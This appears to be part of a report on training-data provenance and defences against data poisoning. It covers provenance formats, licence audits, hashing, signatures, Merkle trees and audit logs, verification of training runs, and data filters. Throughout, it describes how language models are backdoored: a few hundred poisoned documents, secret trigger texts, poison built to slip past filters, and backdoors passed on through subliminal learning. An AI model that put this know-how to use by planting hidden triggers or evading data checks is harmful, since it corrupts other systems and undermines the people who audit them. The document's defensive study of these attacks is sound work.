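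The gap matters more as synthetic text becomes more common. In the same sample, there was less than 0.1% as much synthetic text as text from web encyclopedias in 2020, but 10% as much in 2024. If synthetic text carries poison from one model to another, as in *Phantom Transfer*, the name of the model that generated it may be one of the few useful clues.

Developers have to keep model-generated data along with the prompt and the model's version number, which aren't enough to recreate it because the model can produce different output from the same prompt and its provider may withdraw the model. The NSA and its partners also tell developers to track the generating model's own training data. With a commercial model, developers can usually learn only what the provider is willing to disclose about that data.

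A reinforcement learning environment is software that sets a model tasks, lets it act, and scores the results. The model learns from its own attempts, so much of the training data does not exist until the run is under way and cannot be hashed in advance. Before the run, the developer can record the version of the environment's code, the origin of the tasks, the starting files and the exact grader, which may be a script or another model. The grader needs particular care because a change to its scoring can change what the model learns even if every task stays the same. During the run, the software has to log each attempt, its score and the version of the model that made it. If the model can browse the web, each page the model opens is new outside data, so its address, access time and hash must be recorded, as they are for a crawled page.

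### What the common formats hold

The main formats serve different purposes, so their fields differ. Datasheets are structured descriptions for people to read. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists their sections, which run from a dataset's motivation to its maintenance. Croissant is a machine-readable format from MLCommons, an AI industry consortium. The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote its standards for organisations that exchange data. CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for software bills of materials, which list a product's components. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes how both now extend to AI. OpenLineage comes from data engineering, where teams use it to monitor processing jobs.

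| Format | What it describes | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | One dataset | Motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution, maintenance |
| Croissant 1.1 | A dataset, with optional detail down to single values | Name, creator, licence, publication date and files, plus optional hashes and PROV links |
| Data and Trust Alliance standards | One dataset | Issuer, origin, method of creation, consent, licence, intended use |
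| CycloneDX ML-BOM | A model as a component of software | Provenance and licence obligations |
| SPDX | Software, with AI profiles for models and datasets | Components, their relationships, licences and provenance |
| OpenLineage | One run of a processing job | The job, the run, and its input and output datasets |

OpenLineage is closest to PROV's idea of an activity, so it suits the seven steps above, though its usual unit is a dataset rather than a document. A bill of materials is more useful for finding which products contain a bad dataset. Datasheets can explain why people made their choices, but they are hard to combine. Mahari and colleagues point out that a developer who trains on hundreds of datasets would struggle to merge hundreds of datasheets, and they propose structured "provenance cards" that software can join together.

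Croissant can describe the data themselves in the most detail. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (29 January 2026) reuses PROV's relations and lets a publisher attach them to a dataset, a file, a field or a single value. A publisher could, for instance, record who labelled each image. The UK's Open Data Institute names Common Crawl among the new adopters, which could matter a great deal because so much training text comes from it.

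In its announcement, MLCommons (2026) advertises "machine-actionable provenance for complete data lineage". The format can record this, but the specification recommends the PROV links without requiring them. Hashes are also optional, although MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets with version numbers. A publisher can therefore comply with the specification without recording how the data was filtered.

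For live datasets, which their publishers keep updating, MLCommons advises against giving hashes for files that are still expected to change, since every update would cause an error. It also advises against a new version number when only the data have changed. Both rules are convenient, but they don't protect the files that are easiest to tamper with. A developer who trains on a live dataset should save a copy and hash it.

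### When the record is wrong

All these formats depend on people to fill in the fields correctly. The best evidence of how well they do this is about licences, and much of it comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts.

*A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the group's first audit, covers 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 widely used collections. Annotators gathered every licence they could find for each dataset, then looked for one that the dataset's creators had applied to the data rather than to the accompanying code. They sorted the results by permitted use and compared them with the labels on three platforms where developers find datasets.

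| Platform | No licence given | Same category as the audit | Too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

After the audit, only about 30% of the datasets still had no known licence. Most of the missing information existed elsewhere but wasn't on the platforms.

The last column counts some blank labels as too permissive. On Hugging Face, the 27% amounts to 505 datasets. For 217 of these, the platform gave no licence although the authors had set limits. Another 164 had a label that allowed commercial use, but the annotators found no licence for the data at all. The platform labelled 122 as open to commercial use against the authors' terms, and the remaining two had smaller mismatches. Outright contradictions therefore make up only part of the 27%. But 309 of the 569 filled-in labels on Hugging Face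 differed from the audit's category, so a filled-in label was not much better than a blank one. Mahari and colleagues think that contributors often copied the code's licence by mistake.

The second audit covered 3,916 text, speech and video datasets and also checked the terms of the websites and models that the data came from. Longpre and colleagues found that 21% of the text was in datasets with a non-commercial licence, while 99.8% was in datasets with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. The second figure overstates how much of the text is restricted, because one restricted source is enough for a whole dataset to count. It also depends on the assumption, which lawyers dispute, that when companies such as OpenAI forbid using a model's output to build competing models, their terms bind everyone who later uses that output. Still, a developer who read only the dataset's licence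 would usually have missed the restriction on its sources.

Information also gets lost as data move from one project to the next. Jewitt and colleagues traced datasets through the models trained on them to the applications that used those models. Of the datasets with a permissive label, 96.5% lacked the licence text that makes the label legally reliable. Even when a dataset had both the text and a copyright notice, only 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Records of which datasets a model was trained on were also incomplete. Jewitt and colleagues could match only 10,193 of the 12,514 dataset names in model descriptions to a real dataset, and *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that just 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

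None of these studies checked hashes, crawl dates or filter versions, so their error rates don't apply directly to those fields. Licences may be easier to record correctly, because authors care about them and anyone can compare a label with the original, whereas nobody minds a wrong filter version until something goes wrong. The errors in the audits also look mostly careless, but someone publishing a poisoned dataset would fill in every field with plausible answers.

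Some security fields, however, are easier to check than a licence. A recipient can recompute a file's hash in minutes and compare a supposedly crawled page with a public archive. Checking hashes can catch errors like the one in the Croissant specification, whose first example has 32-character values in a field for SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 characters. Without access to the supplier's systems, the recipient can't check who labelled an image, what prompt a model received or whether a filter ran. A signature would show who made those claims, but the claims could still be false. PROV allows a record to have its own provenance, so a developer can note beside each field who supplied it and whether anyone has checked it.

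## How do hashes, signatures and logs protect the record?

Anyone can recompute a file's hash, but the result only helps if they have a trustworthy value to compare it with. If an attacker can change both a file and its published hash, the two will still match. Signatures and logs make it harder to change both unnoticed.

### Checking a download

SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash, turns a file of any size into a value of 32 bytes. A hash check at download has four steps:

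1. The curator runs SHA-256 on each file while compiling the dataset.
2. The curator publishes the result next to the file's address.
3. The downloader fetches the file, perhaps years later, and runs SHA-256 on whatever arrives.
4. The downloader keeps the file if the two values match and discards it if they don't.

Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so checking hashes catches any image swapped through split-view poisoning. A single modern processor core can hash roughly 1 gigabyte per second, so 4 terabytes of text takes only a little over an hour.

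Few developers used to check downloaded data against hashes. Of the ten image datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, only two came with hashes. For each of those two, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked the hashes. Curators added SHA-256 hashes to six more datasets after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program behind 75% of the download requests they had observed.

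A hash can reveal only changes made after it was recorded. If a stranger took over a domain in 2021 and replaced an image, and the curator first hashed the images in 2023, the replacement would pass the check. Carlini and colleagues published backup hashes for the datasets where they had original or nearly original copies, but other old lists may have no early copy to hash.

### The price of an exact match

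Websites often have harmless reasons to recompress images, crop them or upload sharper versions, but each of these edits changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, using a copy downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A check that rejected every mismatch would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, and left the developer with a third of the original dataset.

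The researchers searched the same dataset for split-view poisoning and found only a speculator's advertisement, so nearly all of those 1.8 million images were probably harmless.

A perceptual hash gives a resized copy of a picture the same value or a similar one, because it summarises what the picture looks like, for example by shrinking it and recording which areas are lighter than their neighbours. But an attacker can run the same calculation, adjust a poisoned image a little at a time to bring its hash closer to the target, and stop when the check would accept it. This doesn't work against SHA-256, because its output doesn't show whether a change has brought the image closer to a match. A perceptual hash may also miss poisoning that relies on changes too small for people to notice.

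Developers can avoid the problem in their own later runs by keeping the images they first downloaded. Curators could avoid it for everyone only by hosting the images themselves, which Carlini and colleagues consider unrealistic for now. The NSA and its partners tell downloaders to discard anything that fails the check. This is the safe choice, but with an old image list it discards so many images that many developers will be tempted to leave the check off.

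### Signing a revision

Suppose an employee of the developer notices that the museum's page gives the wrong year for the bridge, and corrects 1887 to 1878 in the stored text. To sign the revision, her software does the following:

1. It computes the hash of the corrected file.
2. It writes a short statement with the old hash, the new hash, the reason for the change, her name and the date.
3. It combines the statement with her private key, a secret number, to produce the signature.

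Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this statement. A certificate, a statement signed by an authority that both sides trust, links the public key to the signer's name. If someone later alters the file, its hash will no longer match the one in the statement, and if they alter the statement, the signature check will fail.

The signature shows who vouched for the file, but not whether its contents are right. If she had signed the page before noticing the error, the signature would have protected the wrong year just as well, and it would protect a poisoned document in the same way.

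A signature alone does not prove when the signer made it, because the signer's own computer supplies the date. To establish the time, the signer needs someone else, such as a timestamp service or a log operator, to record the signature when it arrives.

### A billion documents under one hash

Hashing each document in a collection of 1 billion with SHA-256 produces 32 gigabytes of hashes. Signing each document separately would take far more space if the developer follows the agencies' advice to use quantum-resistant signatures. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, the main US standard for these, is 2,420 bytes, so a billion of them would take up 2.4 terabytes.

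A Merkle tree lets the developer sign once. Software hashes the documents, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value is left, called the root. With four documents whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, and with ‖ meaning "joined to", the calculation is:

left = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

right = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(left ‖ right)

The developer signs only the root. To prove that document 3 is in the collection, the developer supplies the document, h₄ and *left*. The recipient hashes the document to get h₃, hashes h₃ and h₄ together to get *right*, then hashes *left* and *right* together. If the result equals the signed root, document 3 was in the collection when the developer signed.

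Each level halves the number of values, so a billion documents need about 30 levels (2³⁰ is 1.07 billion). The proof contains one 32-byte hash per level, or 960 bytes in total. Doubling the collection adds 32 bytes to the proof. The developer still has to store or recompute the 32 gigabytes of document hashes, but the recipient needs only the root and the proof, and sees none of the other documents.

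Proving that a document is absent takes more work than proving that it is present. If the developer sorts the hashes before building the tree, they can prove absence by showing that the two hashes on either side of where the document's hash would be are neighbours, but someone has to check that the whole list is sorted. Even then, the proof covers only exact copies, so a version with one extra space could still be in the collection.

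### Logs that only grow

A dataset under active development has a new root after every change. An append-only log records these changes in order. The log is itself a Merkle tree, and its operator signs a new root after each batch of entries. The operator can prove that an entry is in the log, and that last month's log is the unaltered beginning of today's, with only a few dozen hashes for each proof. If an intruder rewrites an entry from January, every later root changes, and anyone who kept one of the original roots can detect it.

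Someone outside the organization has to keep a copy of the log's root hash, because an operator who holds both the log and the signing key could change January's entries, rebuild the whole log and sign it again. The agencies want a database that no single party can alter undetected. Signing alone doesn't achieve that, but sending each new root to a customer or an auditor would. A daily root is 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the data.

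Public logs can also reveal an attack that the hashes in a dataset's list can't. Carlini and colleagues' hash check assumes that the maintainer gives everyone the same honest list, but someone who broke into the maintainer's systems could send a single target a poisoned list with matching hashes. The researchers suggest a public log of what maintainers distribute, modelled on Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that authorities issue to websites. A downloader could then check that everyone else received the same list. The log needs to hold only hashes, so the developer can still delete a document when the law requires it.

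The agencies say a developer should abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check, a rule that depends on these signatures. It is much harsher than the rule for downloads, under which the developer loses only the file that doesn't match. The difference makes sense because a bad image hash casts doubt on one image, while a bad certificate leaves the developer unable to tell which entries to trust.

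The rule leaves some practical problems to the developer. A missed certificate renewal could stop a run, so it would be wise to do the check before booking the hardware. A large run can also read data for weeks after the check. To cover that period, the software would have to hash each file as it reads it and compare the result with the log.

### Chaining the steps together

A signature on a finished dataset doesn't cover how the developer made it. Attestations fill that gap, because in each one a named party signs a statement that it performed a certain step on certain data. in-toto, an open framework from software security, links such statements into a chain. The owner of the pipeline first signs a layout, which lists the steps, their order and the key allowed to sign each one. The software for each step then signs a record of the hashes of its inputs and outputs. For the museum's page,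 the records might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Step | Whose key signs | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Crawler | None | 7c1e |
| Stripping markup | Extraction server | 7c1e | 04ba |
| Deduplication | Deduplication server | 04ba | 04ba |
| Translation | Translation server | 04ba | e93d |

To check the dataset, a recipient verifies each signature against the layout, confirms that each output is the next step's input, and compares the last output with the file they received. If the log were unsigned, an intruder could swap the text between two steps and edit both entries to match. Because the entries are signed, the intruder would also need the keys for both steps, or control of the machines that hold them.

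SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades provenance records by how hard they are to forge. At the first level of its build track, a record has to exist. At the second, a hosted service has to produce and sign it. At the third, the service must also keep the signing key out of reach of the scripts whose work it records. Applied to data, the third level means that a filtering script should not be able to sign the statement that it ran correctly.

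These methods suit software better than data. A recipient who doubts a program can often rebuild it from its source code and compare the result. That rarely works for a translation model's output, so the recipient has to rely on the signed record.

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, removes most of the work of managing long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, such as a work email, and Sigstore issues a certificate for a new key that is valid for about ten minutes. The signer's software signs with that key, Sigstore records the signature in a public log, and the software deletes the key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has released a tool that signs AI models this way. It hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, and the same method works for a folder of training data.

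An attestation can show that a particular version of a filter ran on particular files, but not whether the filter removed anything harmful. A chain of valid signatures can therefore make a dataset look better examined than it is.

### Stolen keys and dishonest signers

A thief with a stolen private key can produce signatures that pass every check, including the certificate check at the start of a training run, until someone notices and revokes the certificate. Suppose a thief takes a key on 1 June and the developer finds out on 1 September. The developer should distrust everything the key signed after 1 June, but the thief could have backdated a poisoned revision to May. Every signature the key ever made is therefore in doubt, unless a log with outside witnesses shows which entries existed on 1 June. With such a log, the developer can keep those entries and audit the rest.

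Developers can keep keys in hardware modules that never release them, although an intruder who controls the attached computer can still use the module to sign. Requiring signatures from two people helps more, because the intruder has to compromise both. Sigstore leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the signer's account can get a valid certificate. The forged signature will appear in the public log, where the real owner can find it if they look.

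Cryptography can't stop a dishonest signer from submitting bad data. A contractor who writes 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples can sign them with their own key, and every check will succeed because the examples haven't changed since the contractor wrote them. The signature does make it hard for the contractor to deny having submitted them. But a certificate may show only that the signer controls an email address, which anyone can abandon.

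### Replaying part of the training

A developer could sign a clean dataset and then train the model on something else. The surest check would be to repeat the training run, but that takes as much computation as the original, and small differences in hardware mean that two runs never end with identical weights (the numbers that a model learns). In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) look for tests that need less computation. The developer gives a verifier a transcript of the run, which contains the data, the code and settings, and copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints). The verifier then tests whether the transcript is genuine.

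The developer must derive the random seed from the data themselves:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ r)

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the training documents, and *r* is a short random number the developer picks. The seed sets the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document changes the whole order, which should make it infeasible to find a fake dataset that fits the real checkpoints.

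The verifier then measures how well each checkpoint has memorised the documents:

M = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on the document)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. Choi and colleagues define M as how much lower the model's loss is on a given document than its average loss on texts held out of training. They found that M is usually highest just after the model has trained on the document and then slowly fades. By testing 1% of the documents, the verifier can check whether M peaks where the transcript records training on them. This exposes invented checkpoints, as well as documents that the developer claimed to use but skipped.

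The memorisation test can't expose documents that the developer never declared, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. To find those, the verifier has to retrain parts of the run and check whether the results match the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues report using 1.3% of the original training compute, but that figure covers the seed and memorisation tests and excludes this retraining, which matters most for finding hidden poison.

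Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and saw the same memorisation pattern in models of up to 1 billion. In one test they secretly added code from GitHub equal to 5% of one segment of the run, or about 25 million tokens, and detected it by retraining that segment. But the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest model came to about 400,000 tokens, roughly 60 times fewer. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect additions this small or the backdoors they might create. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist when the run begins.

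The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, and has to see the data, weights and code, which few companies would show an outsider.

### Letting the hardware vouch

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and that an outsider can trace the signature to the manufacturer. A developer could use this signed measurement to show which training program ran, without revealing the model.

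The measurement at launch doesn't cover the data, which are usually too large for the protected memory. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adds them by hashing each record as the training program reads it from the disk. Training programs read records in random order, so the system uses a type of hash that gives the same total whatever the order. The paper reports an overhead of less than 11% for common operations on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI work. The stated aim was a low overhead compared with ordinary confidential computing on the same machine, so the figure may not include the overhead of confidential computing itself.

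This is probably the most practical way to tie a language model to its data currently, but the outsider has to trust Intel and NVIDIA. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping a GPU. That is reasonable if a cloud company runs the machines for a customer, but a bigger omission if the developer under suspicion keeps them in its own building.

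*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most protected environments now in use run on ordinary processors, where training a large model is often impractical. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore lets fine-tuning run outside the protected environment. The provider commits to hashes of the intermediate states, and a protected processor later recomputes a sample of the work.

Sampling is more likely to catch tampering when more of the run has been altered. If a provider tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking 50 at random would catch it more than 99% of the time. If only one block was altered, the chance is 5%. An attacker who needs only a few hundred documents therefore has a strong reason to put them in as few blocks as possible.

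### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the model, and without requiring trust in a hardware maker. The developer first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints that lock in the data and weights without revealing them. Software then rewrites each training step as a large set of equations. The developer proves that every intermediate value satisfies the equations, and random challenges make cheating almost certain to fail. For instance, checking a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds of challenges, because each round halves the problem.

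Verifying such a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) shows in a review of reported computing requirements. For language models, researchers have mostly studied LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original model fixed. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves each step of this process for models of up to 13 billion parameters, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports shorter times. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with two earlier ones, Kaizen and ZKAudit, which were tested on image models. The systems' developers reported all the times below, using different hardware.

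| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each step of training | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |
| ZKAudit | Each step of training | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step |
| zkLoRA | Each step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Each step of LoRA fine-tuning | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |
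| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds, once |

These proofs are too slow for full training runs. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps. Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one step for an image model about a twelfth of GPT-2's size. Even at that speed, proving the whole GPT-2 run would take six months.

Proving fine-tuning is closer to feasible. Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on zkLoRA, estimate that its proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the training step. A fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps, which normally takes 20 to 40 minutes, would need two to four weeks of proving on one GPU. A hospital or a bank might accept that for a model it rarely updates. But the proof starts from the original model, so it can't rule out a backdoor from pretraining.

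If a proof were tied to a commitment to the training data, auditors could also ask questions about the data later. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how ZKAudit's users first prove that the committed data produced the committed weights, then answer auditors' queries with further proofs. However, if the developer committed to poisoned data, the first proof would still correctly confirm that the model was trained on that data.

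zkLLMPoT is much faster because it doesn't prove training at all, although its full title calls it a proof of training. The developer commits to the finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The 131 seconds is also a total from separate tests of the main operations on artificial inputs, not the time for one complete proof. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the result as a guarantee of the model's provenance. A model with a backdoor could pass easily, because the auditor wouldn't know which trigger to include in the text.

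## How are training data checked and cleaned, and what gets through?

Hashes and signatures can show that the museum's page hasn't changed since the developer stored it, but not whether it was fit to store. Developers leave most of that decision to software, because nobody can read a billion documents. They usually run the checks that need the least computation first, so that the more demanding ones have less to process.

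### Rules and repeats

The first checks compare the data with a schema, a description of what each field should contain. TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source library from Google, can infer a schema from a sample and then report records that break it, such as a record with no date. Deequ, a similar library from Amazon, lets engineers write tests, for instance that no identifier appears twice or that every year falls between 1000 and 2026. Both libraries are good at catching errors caused by faulty software, but a wrong value that obeys the rules will pass.

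Many of these tests check one field at a time, so they miss changes in how fields relate to each other. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) shows that poisoning can exploit this. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 portraits, 500 are tagged "smiling", 500 are tagged "glasses", and 250 have both tags. If someone raised the overlap to 300 but kept both totals at 500, every single-field test would give the same result, but a model trained on the portraits would learn that people with glasses smile more. Comparing pairs of fields would reveal the change, but 1,000 fields make almost 500,000 pairs, and the developer would need figures from clean data for each.

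Deduplication looks for repetition. Software finds exact copies by comparing hashes. To find near-copies, it can split each document into overlapping runs of a few words and estimate how many runs two documents share:

similarity = (runs found in both documents) / (runs found in either)

A developer might treat any two documents with a similarity score above 0.8 as copies and keep only one. This also helps with security, because a poisoned page pasted onto 250 websites then appears only once in the training data. But it doesn't remove poisoned pages that are worded differently from one another.

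### Filters for bad writing

A quality classifier is a small model that scores text by how closely it resembles examples of good writing. A perplexity filter instead measures how well a language model predicts the text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Garbled text has high perplexity and highly repetitive text has low perplexity, so developers may discard text at both extremes.

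Dataset builders usually filter captioned images with a model trained on images and captions, which scores how well each picture matches its caption. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how the makers of LAION-5B used this test to reduce 12 to 15 billion downloaded pairs to 5.85 billion.

The best evidence that such filters catch poison comes from Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*. To help dataset owners find out who had trained on their data, they planted text that taught a language model a secret response to a secret prompt. The planted text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. An off-the-shelf quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every planted text as low quality.

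Bouaziz and colleagues didn't try to hide the planted text, which reads like a jumble of unconnected words. They also don't report how many clean documents the classifier rated as low quality, so it's unknown how much clean text would be lost in catching all the poison. Their second claim, that a perplexity filter would work too, has less support, because they report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the planted text but no figure for clean text. Ordinary web pages may well score about the same.

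The experiment therefore shows that simple filters can stop careless poisoning, but not that they would stop poison written in fluent prose.

### Looking for the odd one out

Outlier detection looks for examples that differ from the rest. A model converts each example into an embedding, a list of numbers taken from the model's internal calculations, and examples with similar content get similar numbers. The software then flags any example whose embedding is far from the others.

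There are several ways to measure "far". Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five detectors on simple two-way classifiers, such as spam filters. Each detector used a different signal:

- the distance from the average of the example's class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the averages of the two classes
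- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example
- how much of the example lies outside the main patterns in the data
- the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour

Earlier poisoning methods failed against these detectors, but Koh and colleagues then designed poisoned data to pass them. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

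The detectors failed partly because they had learned what was normal from data that already contained poisoned examples. A poisoned example doesn't look isolated if its nearest neighbours are poisoned too. Koh and colleagues note that outlier detectors work well on errors that occur independently, but an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples.

These experiments favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test questions and the training method. The classifiers were far simpler than a language model. But the experiments show that a defence can look strong until someone tests it with poisoned data designed to get past it, and that could happen with any filter.

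Developers can make a detector more effective by setting it up with separate data they trust. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) compared this approach with letting the detector learn from the poisoned data, which could make it much weaker. On two image datasets, when the poison couldn't influence the detector, none of the attacks tested raised the error rate above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data added.

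Gupta and Passerone use ImageBind, an existing model, to produce embeddings of images, then train an ordinary classifier on the embeddings to tell clean images from poisoned ones. In tests on 176,200 images and three kinds of attack, the best version also performed well on collections that differed from its training data. But it recognises poisoned images by their resemblance to known examples. Gupta and Passerone propose adding a new detector for each new attack, which requires someone to discover the attack first.

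### Test scores and second opinions

Another method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), removes examples that make the model worse. The developer trains a model with and without each example, compares the two on a trusted test, and rejects the example if it lowers the score. This works for small classifiers but would take a billion training runs for a billion documents. Testing documents in groups would take fewer runs but make a single bad document harder to notice.

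More seriously, poisoned data can do harm without lowering the score. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises a study of medical misinformation by Alber and colleagues (2025). When they put misinformation into 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change. RONI would have missed this poison unless the trusted test covered the same medical topics.

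The most thorough automatic check is to have a language model read each document and assess its content. Unlike the other checks, this one could catch the museum's wrong year, especially if the model could look up other pages about the bridge. If it can't, it may have learned 1887 from the same page and miss the error.

A reviewer can also check claims against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as one between a drug and the disease it treats. Alber and colleagues used a biomedical knowledge graph to screen a model's answers. According to the review, their system caught 91.9% of harmful passages (recall), and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (precision). This is encouraging evidence that software can check meaning as well as style, but the precision wouldn't carry over to training data, where harmful passages are far rarer.

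### Finding 250 documents in a billion

Suppose a collection of 1 billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for a crude backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A detector has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. The results would be:

poisoned documents flagged = 0.95 × 250 ≈ 238

clean documents flagged = 0.001 × 999,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000

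Only about one flagged document in 4,200 is poisoned. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one clean document in 4 million. You also can't tell from the number of flags whether the collection contains poison. If the detector's mistakes are random, a clean collection would produce about 1,000,000 flags, give or take 1,000, so 238 more from poisoned documents wouldn't stand out.

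Reviewing the flagged documents at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers would have to stay alert through thousands of harmless documents for each poisoned one, and a minute is hardly enough to check even a simple fact, such as the date of a bridge. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of security in health systems, calls comprehensive screening by experts "impractical and prohibitively expensive".

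Deleting flagged documents automatically is much cheaper than having people read them. The flagged documents are 0.1% of the collection, and developers already discard far more than that for poor quality. About 12 poisoned documents would remain, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests. For pretraining data, it makes sense to delete everything the detector flags, without review.

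The main drawback is that false positives tend to cluster in unusual text, such as poetry, dialects and rare languages. If the collection held 300,000 documents in Welsh and the detector had seen little Welsh, it could delete nearly all of them and still have a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Developers should check what kinds of documents a filter removes as well as how many.

Adding a second detector of the same quality changes the figures, depending on how the developer combines the two:

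| Rule for flagging | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 238 | 1,000,000 | 12 |
| Both detectors agree | 226 | 1,000 | 24 |
| Either detector objects | 249 | 2,000,000 | 1 |

If documents are flagged only when both detectors agree, people could review them in about 20 hours. Automatically deleting every document that either detector flags would leave almost no poison. But these figures depend on the detectors making independent mistakes. Two detectors that both react to strange wording would mostly flag the same clean documents and miss the same poisoned ones.

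Fine-tuning data are much easier to review. If 90 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, the same single detector flags about 86 of them along with 100 clean examples. One person could read all 186 in an afternoon, and almost half would be poisoned.

All of these figures depend on the assumed recall of 95%. Developers can measure recall only on poison they already know about. If new poison contains nothing that the detector looks for, recall on it could be close to zero.

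### Preferences hidden in numbers

Training data can pass on a model's preference even when nothing in the data looks suspicious, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises experiments on this that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. A "teacher" model with a preference for a particular animal generated data, and Cloud and colleagues filtered out every explicit reference to that animal. A "student" model trained on the remaining data still picked up the preference. In the best-known version, the animal was an owl and the data were sequences of numbers.

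Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the models' shared starting weights. They proved that if a teacher and student begin with the same weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher produces moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the data contain. In their tests, the effect largely disappeared between unrelated models, which suggested that it required shared starting weights.

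Tang and colleagues tested that condition on small open models. They trained teachers to favour certain animals, had them produce number sequences, and trained students on the filtered sequences. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference. They then counted how often a student was more likely than every control to name the animal. The models in the table are versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, except in the last two rows.

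| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

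Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary for the effect, but without them it is usually very small. There were exceptions, including one rise of 61.1 points between models with different starting weights and data order. The percentages depend on which training settings the researchers tried, so they don't show how often the effect would occur in practice.

Longer training could strengthen the preference but made the student worse at predicting text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which the trait disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor can spread in the same way, but the effect is sensitive to the exact setup.

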